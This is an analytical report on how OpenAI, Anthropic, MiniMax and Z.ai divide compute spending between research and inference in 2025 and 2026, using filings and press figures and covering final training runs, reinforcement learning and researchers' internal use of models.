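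We should count the inference that Microsoft hosts for OpenAI's models if we want to measure how much computing people's use of those models requires. But we should leave it out when judging what OpenAI chose to do with its compute, because OpenAI cannot move Microsoft's chips to research. The case for leaving it out became stronger in April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving revenue from this inference.

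### Plans and results for 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the company's court case with Elon Musk that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. That is about three times its 2025 bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), he attributed the rising cost both to developing more advanced models and to serving more people, but the report does not split the spending between the two.

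Forecasts reported a few months earlier do include a split between training and inference. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and Muppidi puts planned inference at $14.1 billion. Training is 69% of the combined $46.1 billion. If the other $3.9 billion of Brockman's budget all went to inference, the research share would be 64%, and if it all went to research, 72%. In each case, the research share would reverse its 2025 decline. Research spending would quadruple, while inference spending would grow by about two-thirds.

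OpenAI's longer forecast has a similar split. The company expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion (66%) on training. A later presentation, from July 2026, put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, compared with the target of roughly $600 billion OpenAI gave in February. Stan (2026) cautions in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the larger figure may cover more kinds of spending.

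Much less data is available for 2026. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) reports that in the first quarter OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and development and made a gross profit of $2.2 billion on revenue of about $5.7 billion. Cost of revenue was therefore about $3.5 billion, and research and development made up 71% of the combined total of the two expenses, almost the same as the 72% for 2025. This gives little evidence that the planned shift toward research had begun, but the ratio also barely changed in 2025, when the compute split changed a great deal.

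The total is easier to follow. Adding operating losses to revenue gives costs of about $15 billion in the first quarter and $19 billion in the second, so OpenAI spent as much in six months as in the whole of 2025. Spending then accelerated further. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects its cash burn (spending minus cash coming in) to be about 80% higher than it had forecast. The extra money could have gone to research, serving or something other than compute.

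If OpenAI keeps to its $50 billion budget, inference would have to cost $25 billion, 77% more than planned, for the year to end with another even split. In 2025 inference cost 27% more than forecast, though OpenAI made that forecast about halfway through the year.

### What the falling share says about OpenAI's aims

The fall in research's share from 74% to 48% is poor evidence that OpenAI had become less interested in building more capable models. OpenAI spent about $3 billion more on research compute in 2025 than in 2024, and ended the year with about three times as much research compute as it started with. The share fell because inference grew even faster.

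Some of that growth was unplanned. If inference had cost the $6.6 billion that OpenAI forecast in the summer, and research had stayed at $7.9 billion, the research share would have been 54%. Unexpected demand therefore explains about 6 points of the 25-point fall. OpenAI expected most of the rest by the middle of the year, although that forecast may include some surprises from the first half.

Nearly half of the inference cost was for people who paid nothing, so the larger inference share does not show that present customers were paying for the expansion either. OpenAI hopes to earn money from free users through advertising, shopping and cheaper subscriptions, and it expects paying users to account for 94% of inference costs by 2030. Serving free users in 2025 was partly an investment in a future business. That business could be an ordinary one, since a company can sell advertisements beside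 a chatbot's answers without making the chatbot far more capable.

The 2026 plan is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted, because it was less exposed to surprises in demand. About 14 points of the planned rise in research's share come from research spending growing faster than revenue, and another 7 come from assuming that inference would cost less per dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent about 64 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025, but the plan assumed about 47 cents, on revenue of $30 billion. At the 2025 rate, inference would cost $19.3 billion and the research share would be 62%. Early results did not support the assumption of cheaper inference. 张 reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 42% in 2025 to 39% in the first quarter of 2026.

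We would expect a company making a capability bet to plan to quadruple its research spending, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an April 2026 memo in which the company called compute "a product constraint" and argued that a shortage would eventually limit its ability to improve its products and serve customers. OpenAI wanted to impress the investors, and it compared its capacity with Anthropic's throughout the memo. The $32 billion for training could include a great deal of work needed just to keep customers from leaving for a rival's model, and OpenAI's reported forecasts do not separate that work from training meant to produce a far more capable model.

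## What do the accounts of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai show?

Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025, compared with about half at OpenAI. Among two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax spent about 79% on research and Z.ai about 95% during parts of the same year. Anthropic's stock-market filing gives its total compute spending for the first nine months of 2026, but the share spent on research in that period is still uncertain.

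### Anthropic's split in 2025

The 2025 estimate comes from Epoch AI, which used figures reported by The Information. As of December 2025, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection for the year was revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Together these imply total expenses of $9.7 billion. The Information also reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and had a gross margin of 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, so the rest of the calculation is short:

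inference = $4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion

research share = $4.1 billion / ($4.1 billion + $2.7 billion) = 60%

The other $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else.

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative", because second-hand reports leave the exact accounting unclear. It assumes, for example, that "training" means all research compute. If Anthropic's figure left out small experiments, the true research share was higher. The $2.7 billion inference figure may be too high, because cost of revenue often includes things other than computing, such as customer support. It may instead be too low if Anthropic records free users' inference as marketing, as OpenAI appears to do. A gross margin of 50% would raise the research share to 65%, and a margin of 30% would lower it to 57%.

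Free use is probably a smaller problem at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of its revenue in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

The total can now be checked against the audited annual accounts in Anthropic's October prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for 2025 was $4.585 billion, 2% above the projection. Compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of that year. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that revenue in the last quarter was 0.69 times compute spending. Revenue that quarter was $2.04 billion, so compute cost about $2.96 billion.

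That makes about $7.3 billion for the year, $0.5 billion more than Epoch AI's two figures combined. The research share was 63% if the whole difference was research and 56% if it was all inference. This check therefore supports the 60% estimate fairly well, but it would miss spending counted under the wrong use, because that wouldn't change the total.

Anthropic's research share was higher than OpenAI's, but OpenAI spent almost twice as much on research compute.

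### Compute and revenue in 2026

Anthropic's main figure for computing is a single expense line, "compute and infrastructure". Sacra notes that it includes spending beyond serving customers' requests, so dividing revenue by it does not give a gross margin. The line excludes personnel costs, which Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts at $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $9.9 billion for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic's line is a better guide to total compute than OpenAI's accounts, which mix pay with research compute, but it reveals less about the split between training and inference.

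The line presumably also includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological datasets. Even at $50 per million tokens, the highest price Sacra lists, an outside customer would have paid about $10,500 for this. This one project was tiny, but a company whose staff use its models all day could do a great deal of such work, and none of it would appear separately in the accounts.

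How Anthropic pays for computing affects what the line measures. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that until recently the company mostly bought services from cloud companies and recorded the expense as capacity became available. A rented chip therefore costs the same in the accounts whether training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. Anthropic is now starting to lease equipment directly, and accountants treat such leases more like investments, spreading the cost over time. This will make future totals harder to compare with those for 2025 and 2026.

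The table below combines totals from Sacra and EconoTimes with ratios from Tully and the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Where no source gives a quarter's figure, it is calculated by subtracting the other quarters from the total or by dividing revenue by the reported ratio.

| Quarter | Revenue (billions) | Compute and infrastructure (billions) | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
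| Q1 2025 | $0.38 | $0.94 | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 | $1.39 | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 | $2.05 | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 | $2.96 | $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 | $3.39 | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 | $5.56 | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 | $9.86 | $0.58 |

Anthropic's revenue was about 15 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while its compute spending was four times as high. In the third quarter, compute costs per dollar of revenue rose by 10 cents, which Anthropic attributes mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. It also estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those cuts, compute would have cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue, so the cuts explain only about 2 cents of the rise.

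These totals show that the 2025 split cannot simply be extended to 2026. Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, inference in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost $6.9 billion, $1.4 billion more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. Inference must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, costing at most 48 cents per dollar even if Anthropic did no research that quarter.

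### Conflicting figures for the first half of 2026

According to Kahn, Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, and its computing and infrastructure for research and development cost $9.7 billion. On these figures, research and development would be 80% of the combined amount.

But the two figures add up to $12.1 billion, and Anthropic's whole compute and infrastructure line for those six months was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion for research is 8% more than that by itself. Other reports support the lower total. Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves a little over $3.3 billion for the first, and this fits Strauss and O'Reilly's statement that compute costs rose 64% between the two quarters. So the $9.7 billion cannot be part of the compute line, and the 80% research share is wrong or at least uses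 a different definition of compute.

The $2.4 billion figure is easier to believe. Subtracting it would leave Anthropic with 85% of its revenue, the same margin as in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Both figures probably come from the same prospectus, so the match suggests that Kahn reported the number correctly, but it doesn't establish that the number includes all of Anthropic's serving costs.

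The $9.7 billion may cover all research and development costs, including pay. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $0.693 billion, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Kahn's two figures, $9.7 billion and $2.4 billion, fit within that total and leave $4.9 billion for sales, administration and other expenses. If the $2.4 billion was all compute, then at most $6.5 billion of the research line was compute, and the other $3.2 billion would be pay and similar costs. That is possible, given that Anthropic spent $1.857 billion on all its staff in the second quarter alone. Alternatively, the $9.7 billion may be total compute under a slightly broader definition, and already include the $2.4 billion.

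The choice between these explanations hardly affects the split. The first gives a research share of up to 73%, and the second up to 75%. How much serving the $2.4 billion leaves out matters far more. If Anthropic records inference for free users elsewhere, for example, some of what looks like research is really serving. The next table shows how the result changes with the cost of serving, using the $8.945 billion total:

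| Serving cost per dollar of revenue | Serving (billions) | Left for research and other uses (billions) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | $2.4 | $6.5 | 73% |
| 30 cents | $4.9 | $4.1 | 45% |
| 40 cents | $6.5 | $2.4 | 27% |

Anthropic's research share in 2026 can't be estimated reliably, because the range of 27% to 73% is too wide to compare with 2025. In 2025 Anthropic spent an average of about $2.05 billion on research compute every six months. It spent more than that in the first half of 2026 unless serving its models cost more than 42 cents per dollar of revenue, nearly three times what Kahn's figure implies.

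Kahn also reports that the cost of serving rose 135% in a year, which implies about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. That was 44% of Anthropic's compute spending at the time, so the research share would have been at most 56%. OpenAI's research share fell as its sales grew in 2025. If both years' figures for Anthropic cover all serving, its research share rose from 56% to 73% while revenue grew fourteenfold, and it was putting most of its compute into research in the same months that paying customers were running into usage limits. This would be useful evidence about Anthropic's priorities, but it depends on whether the $2.4 billion is complete.

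### The case for more disclosure

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run the AI Disclosures Project, argue that the prospectus has two important gaps. The first concerns Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in Anthropic, sell it computing and distribute its models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic names its suppliers and lists its future commitments to them, but it does not disclose how much it has paid each of these three companies, what the payments were for, or how much it earns through each. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic had not yet filed its computing contracts with them, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, requires companies to disclose contracts on which their business substantially depends.

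The second gap is about how much Anthropic produces. The company does not report how many tokens its models processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full, and say investors cannot judge whether the computing behind its growth will earn a return. They want AI developers to follow the example of oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average price and average cost of production. They think existing SEC rules could largely close the first gap, but that the second needs new standards, including a common definition of a token.

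They also argue that disclosure matters more at Anthropic than at most companies because ordinary shareholders will have little control. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters.

The token figures would do much to settle the split. Outsiders could use them to work out the cost of serving and subtract it from compute spending, leaving the cost of research, internal use and idle capacity. Figures on capacity in use would then help separate the idle capacity from the rest.

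Outsiders cannot calculate how many tokens Anthropic sold from its revenue. Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage-based sales in the first nine months of 2026. Sacra lists prices from $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5, one of the cheaper models, to $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1. That revenue would buy about 0.5 quadrillion tokens at the higher price and about 13 quadrillion at the lower. Discounts for reused input widen the range further.

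The comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because barrels of oil are fairly similar while the cost of a token depends on the model's size. A company could therefore report a falling average cost per token because its customers had moved to smaller models. Reporting the cost for each model would avoid this problem but reveal more to competitors.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to be careful about such figures, though this may not be why it left them out. Forlini quotes Anthropic's concern that suppliers who are also competitors may "gain insight" into its computing needs. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices in response to the margins Anthropic has already made public, and figures for cost per token would make this easier.

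Strauss and O'Reilly published their article on November 3, 2026, the day after Anthropic first amended its prospectus, so their criticism concerns only the first two versions. Anthropic later filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 10 and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai both went public in January 2026, and their listing documents separate computing costs more clearly than Anthropic's reported figures do. Epoch AI used these documents to work out each company's spending. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute, $38 million on inference and $48 million on staff, out of total expenses of $314 million. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute, $9 million on inference and $72 million on staff, out of total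 expenses of $312 million.

Both companies had very little revenue compared with these costs. MiniMax took in $53 million during its nine months and Z.ai $27 million during its six. To see how this affects the split, let R be research compute spending per dollar of revenue and S be inference spending per dollar of revenue. Then:

research share = R / (R + S)

| Company | R | S | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
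| Anthropic | $0.91 | $0.60 | 60% |
| MiniMax | $2.68 | $0.72 | 79% |
| Z.ai | $6.78 | $0.33 | 95% |

The companies differ most in R, their research spending relative to revenue. If Z.ai had spent as much as Anthropic on inference per dollar of revenue, its research share would still have been 92%. MiniMax spent more than Anthropic on inference per dollar of revenue, but its research share was higher because its research spending was so large relative to its revenue.

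We would expect this from small developers whatever their view of the future, because they have to pay for research before they have anything to sell. A company that only wanted to sell an ordinary chatbot would therefore start with a high research share, which would fall if its sales grew faster than its research budget.

The research share is also a poor way to judge which company was making the largest attempt to build more capable models. The amount spent matters more. Z.ai had the highest share of the three, but at its first-half rate it would have spent about $370 million on research compute in a year, while Anthropic spent $4.1 billion.

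Z.ai's small inference bill may also understate how much people used its models. Both Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their models, so anyone with suitable chips can run them. Sacra describes customers using independent providers to run similar models from two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Someone else then pays for the inference, and the developer's accounts show a higher research share than if it had served those users itself.

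Timing could also matter, because in six months one large training effort could raise the research share a good deal, and a new product could lower it just as quickly. Anthropic's figures are less sensitive to this because they cover a full year, but they come from press reports of a projection.

### Do growing developers follow the same path?

Anthropic's recent history suggests that MiniMax and Z.ai were at an earlier stage of the same kind of business. In early 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute of all kinds for every dollar of revenue, while MiniMax spent $3.40 and Z.ai $7.11 during their reporting periods. A year later, Anthropic's figure had fallen below $1 because its revenue grew much faster than its compute spending. MiniMax and Z.ai could follow the same course if they find enough customers, but their accounts cover less than a year, which is too short to show whether they are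 doing so.

Research's share of compute spending falls only if research spending per dollar of revenue (R) falls faster than inference spending per dollar of revenue (S). At OpenAI, R fell from about $1.35 in 2024 to $0.60 in 2025, while S rose. At Anthropic, S seems to have fallen very quickly in 2026, so research could have taken a larger share even as total compute spending fell relative to revenue. A company's research share can therefore grow because its models become cheaper to run, without any change in its plans.

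All three companies put more than half of their compute spending into research in 2025, and the two with the least revenue had the highest shares. Revenue covered less than half of expenses at Anthropic, about a sixth at MiniMax and less than a tenth at Z.ai, so investors were paying for much of the research. Investors' willingness to fund it shows that they expected much larger sales in the future, which fits both explanations of the buildout.

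| Company and period | Revenue | Total compute | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
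| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

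## How much research compute goes into the training runs that produce frontier models?

Final training runs take up a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and for 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over slightly later periods. Some of the remaining research compute goes to inference, so dividing compute by type of computation can give very different shares from dividing it by purpose.

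### The three estimates

Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of each company's final training runs by its total research compute spending. A company pays for research months before it releases the resulting model, so they compared each period's spending with the models released about a quarter later.

| Developer | Spending period | Models released | Research compute | Final runs (implied) | Share |
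|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | April 2024 – March 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu calculated most costs from the number of operations, as described earlier. They define a final run as both pre-training and post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model with methods such as reinforcement learning. If a company released several versions of one base model, they counted the base only once.

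MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue, and if it also used a third of the research compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%.

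The spending totals may also be too low. MiniMax's $141 million is almost the same as the $142 million that Epoch AI elsewhere gives for the first nine months of 2025. If the $141 million also covers nine months, Denain and Wu compared nine months of spending with a full year of models. A full year at the same rate would cost $188 million, which would lower the share to 17%. For Z.ai, Epoch AI gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. If Z.ai spent more than that in late 2024, its share is below 12%. The Z.ai total also leaves out the cost of the company's own servers. All of these corrections would lower the shares, so they support the finding that final runs are a minority of research spending.

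The shares would be higher if they measured operations instead of dollars. Chips running experiments spend more time idle than chips running final training runs, because researchers deal with failed jobs and wait between runs. If OpenAI's final runs had 30% utilization and its other research 15%, then the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 18% of the operations.

### OpenAI's $5 billion

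OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024 and about $4.5 billion on all other research compute. Epoch AI gives a range for each main model. The last column below uses the midpoint of each range and, for every model except GPT-4.5, the earlier cost of $22 million per 10^25 operations.

| Model | Epoch AI's range | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days | $390 million |
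| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10^25 operations | $50 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24–10^26 operations | $22 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24–10^25 operations | $7 million |

These add up to about $470 million. OpenAI's early reasoning models and GPT-4o updates add a little more, since Epoch AI assumes that each used only a fraction of the compute of the model it was built on.

GPT-4.5 accounts for about four-fifths of the total cost of final runs, so the 9.6% is largely an estimate of one run, which probably lasted from May to September 2024. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, the top of its estimated range, final runs were about 26% of research compute. A less precise Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 implies a cost of about $140 million, which would make the final runs' share 4–5%.

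### Where the rest goes

Research compute is used to run small experiments, repeat promising ones at larger sizes, generate training data, and train models that are later abandoned. It is also used for evaluations, in which researchers give a model test problems and score its answers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments".

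None of them publishes an itemized budget, but *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) draws on detailed records from a much smaller project, the development of the speech model Moshi. For each part of the model and each phase of training, the final run used between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute. About 42% of all runs used less than one chip-day each and together accounted for almost none of the compute. The most demanding 13% of runs used 89% of it.

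Failed runs accounted for only about a tenth of Moshi's development compute. Ablations, which are experiments that change or remove one ingredient to see whether it matters, accounted for about another tenth. Much of the compute therefore went to large runs that neither failed nor produced the released model. A company like OpenAI may divide its work differently, but Moshi's example shows that exploration need not consist mainly of small tests.

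Generating data can also take a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports on Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3's developers used about 4.9 million chip-hours of inference to write training data and to remove problems that the model already solved too often to learn much from. This inference, none of which served customers, would keep about 560 chips busy for a year.

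### Why followers may need fewer experiments

A company at the frontier has many plausible ideas to test and cannot know beforehand which will work on a large model. A company behind the frontier can skip many of those tests by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu list several ways to do this, including reading published papers, hearing rumors, studying how a rival's model behaves and training on that model's output. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide what to work on. If this is right, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs than leaders do.

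MiniMax fits the prediction, and there is independent evidence that it copied from a leader. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive, and it is weaker still because much of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears if Hailuo is excluded or a longer spending period is used.

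A company can keep its product up to date more cheaply by imitating others, so one that spends billions on exploration presumably wants to lead. But it may want to lead because customers pay more for the best model. The spending therefore doesn't establish that the company expects a dramatic rise in capability.

### How reinforcement learning blurs the split

In reinforcement learning, a single training run includes a great deal of inference. Suppose a model is learning to solve mathematics problems:

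1. The training system gives the model a batch of problems.
2. The model writes one or more attempts at each problem, called rollouts. Its parameters stay fixed, so this step is inference.
3. A program checks the answers and scores each attempt.
4. The system adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This step is training.
5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

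The system has to keep generating new rollouts because each update changes how the model would answer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements from systems that wait for the rollouts to finish before each update. Rollouts took roughly 70% of the time in one case, 85% in another and more than 90% when the answers were long. Systems generate rollouts with the same kind of software that companies use to serve customers.

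*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter model used 20 servers to generate attempts and 8 to update the model. The average attempt was 14,628 tokens long, and the update servers spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The paper estimates that inference used about five times as much compute as training, but its figures suggest ten times, since eight servers working a quarter of the time do as much as two working full time. The smaller model used seven servers to generate attempts and two for updates, and the same calculation gives 14 to 1, which matches the paper's ratio.

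Someone who sorts compute by type would count most of reinforcement learning as inference. As developers do more of it, the inference share would rise even if they had no more customers than before.

### GPT-5's smaller final run

A lab can make its final training run smaller without doing less research. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5 did. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before.

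The reason was a change in method. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using them could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. (The $200 million is a round number, about half the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 above.)

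OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because this would have required more experiments and training data than it had time for, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's research compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, or $7.9 billion according to the newer figures cited above. Epoch AI therefore thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Someone who judged OpenAI's ambitions by its final training runs would have thought it was scaling back, even though its research compute spending rose by more than half that year.

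Epoch AI expected final runs to start growing again once post-training became a large part of their compute. It also notes that "training compute" is hard to define. If a large model generates the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could reasonably include the compute used to train the larger one.

Developers can also move research compute from one model to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company placed extra security restrictions on Astra, a model it was developing. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads OpenAI measured, although earlier restrictions had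 already reduced their share. Most of the chips stayed in research, so the decline for Astra-class models alone overstates the decline in research compute.

### Internal inference

Developers increasingly use their own models to help with research, often through agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as writing code or monitoring an experiment. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization. Before June, they had worked less than the humans did.

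The dollar figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so the computing probably cost OpenAI less. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of this use had recently been doubling about every month.

Internal inference could quickly become a large part of OpenAI's compute spending. For a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI has 2,000 researchers, an invented number, and each uses an average of $3,000 of inference a day for 250 days a year. That comes to $1.5 billion, or 3% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Usage can't keep doubling every month for long, but if it did so for three more months, the yearly rate would reach $12 billion, or 24%.

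Staff also use models that customers cannot yet buy. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. OpenAI researchers' spending on agents rose steeply in late July 2026, and Willison (2026) guesses that they had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

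Much of OpenAI's internal inference supports the development of better models, although it looks like serving to an outsider measuring tokens or electricity. OpenAI says it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. More agent use does not guarantee faster progress, since OpenAI still expects bottlenecks elsewhere, including in compute, but it is direct evidence of what the company is trying to do. Some internal inference is not evidence of this kind. When a salesperson uses a model to write an email, for example, it is an ordinary business expense.

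### A proposal to track compute by use

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record how much compute they use for each activity. Its categories are pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment (serving).

They want to find out how far AI has taken over AI research. If a company's internal inference grows faster than the inference it serves to customers, automation is a likely reason. If the two grow together, the company may simply be getting bigger. They also propose tracking compute's share of all research spending, including pay. That share could rise because of more agents or larger training runs, and the breakdown by activity would help tell which.

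Chan and colleagues think the data would be fairly easy to collect, because companies already track compute closely to control costs and plan infrastructure. Software could label each job sent to the chips and sort the logs of internal agents. The main difficulty is that companies might define the categories differently. The results would also be commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

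Industry totals would be weak evidence of any one company's motive. A company's own figures would be much more useful, since they would separate internal inference from serving, but they would not distinguish experiments aimed at much greater capability from those aimed at lower costs. And because the proposal counts operations, experiments that leave chips idle would make up a smaller share of the figures than of the company's budget.

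### Sorting compute by purpose

To judge motive, it makes more sense to sort compute by its purpose than by what the chips are doing. The table shows both breakdowns for a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion on compute.

| Activity | Type of computation | Purpose | Spending (billions) | Changes sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, experiments and abandoned models | Training | Research | $2.5 | No |
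| Updates in reinforcement learning | Training | Research | $0.2 | No |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Inference | Research | $0.8 | Yes |
| Generating training data and evaluating models | Inference | Research | $0.9 | Yes |
| Agents and unreleased models used by researchers | Inference | Research | $0.6 | Yes |
| Training a smaller copy of a model to cut serving costs | Training | Serving | $0.3 | Yes |
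| Answering users' requests | Inference | Serving | $4.7 | No |

Only the smaller copy moves from training to serving. Companies would probably record it as research, but its purpose is to serve existing customers more cheaply.

The company spends 30% of its budget on training when spending is classified by type of computation, and 50% on research when it is classified by purpose. The two shares can move in opposite directions. If the company doubled its spending on rollouts and research agents and changed nothing else, its training share would fall to 26% while its research share would rise to 56%.

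## How much of the world's AI capacity trains frontier models, and is the balance moving toward inference?

Five frontier developers used a little over a third of the AI computing capacity running worldwide at the end of 2025. Their research took perhaps a fifth of the world's capacity, and their final training runs took about 2%. Several research and consulting firms say the industry as a whole is moving from training to inference, but their dates for the crossover range from 2025 to 2033, partly because they count different things.

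### The five developers' share

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. It estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million worldwide by the same date. Some of those chips were not yet running, because it takes time to build them into servers and install them. About 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

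| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | 38% | 51% |

The 51% is probably too high. Epoch AI's central estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta already assume a delay of about one quarter, so a longer delay would reduce them too. Assuming a two-quarter delay for all five developers, they had about 5.6 million H100-equivalents, or 47% of the total. That fits Epoch AI's conclusion that they probably had less than half of the world's AI compute.

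Epoch AI's estimates for the five add up to about 1.5 million chips at the end of 2024, and the world's stock tripled during 2025. The five's share of all chips sold therefore rose from about 22% to about 31% in a year.

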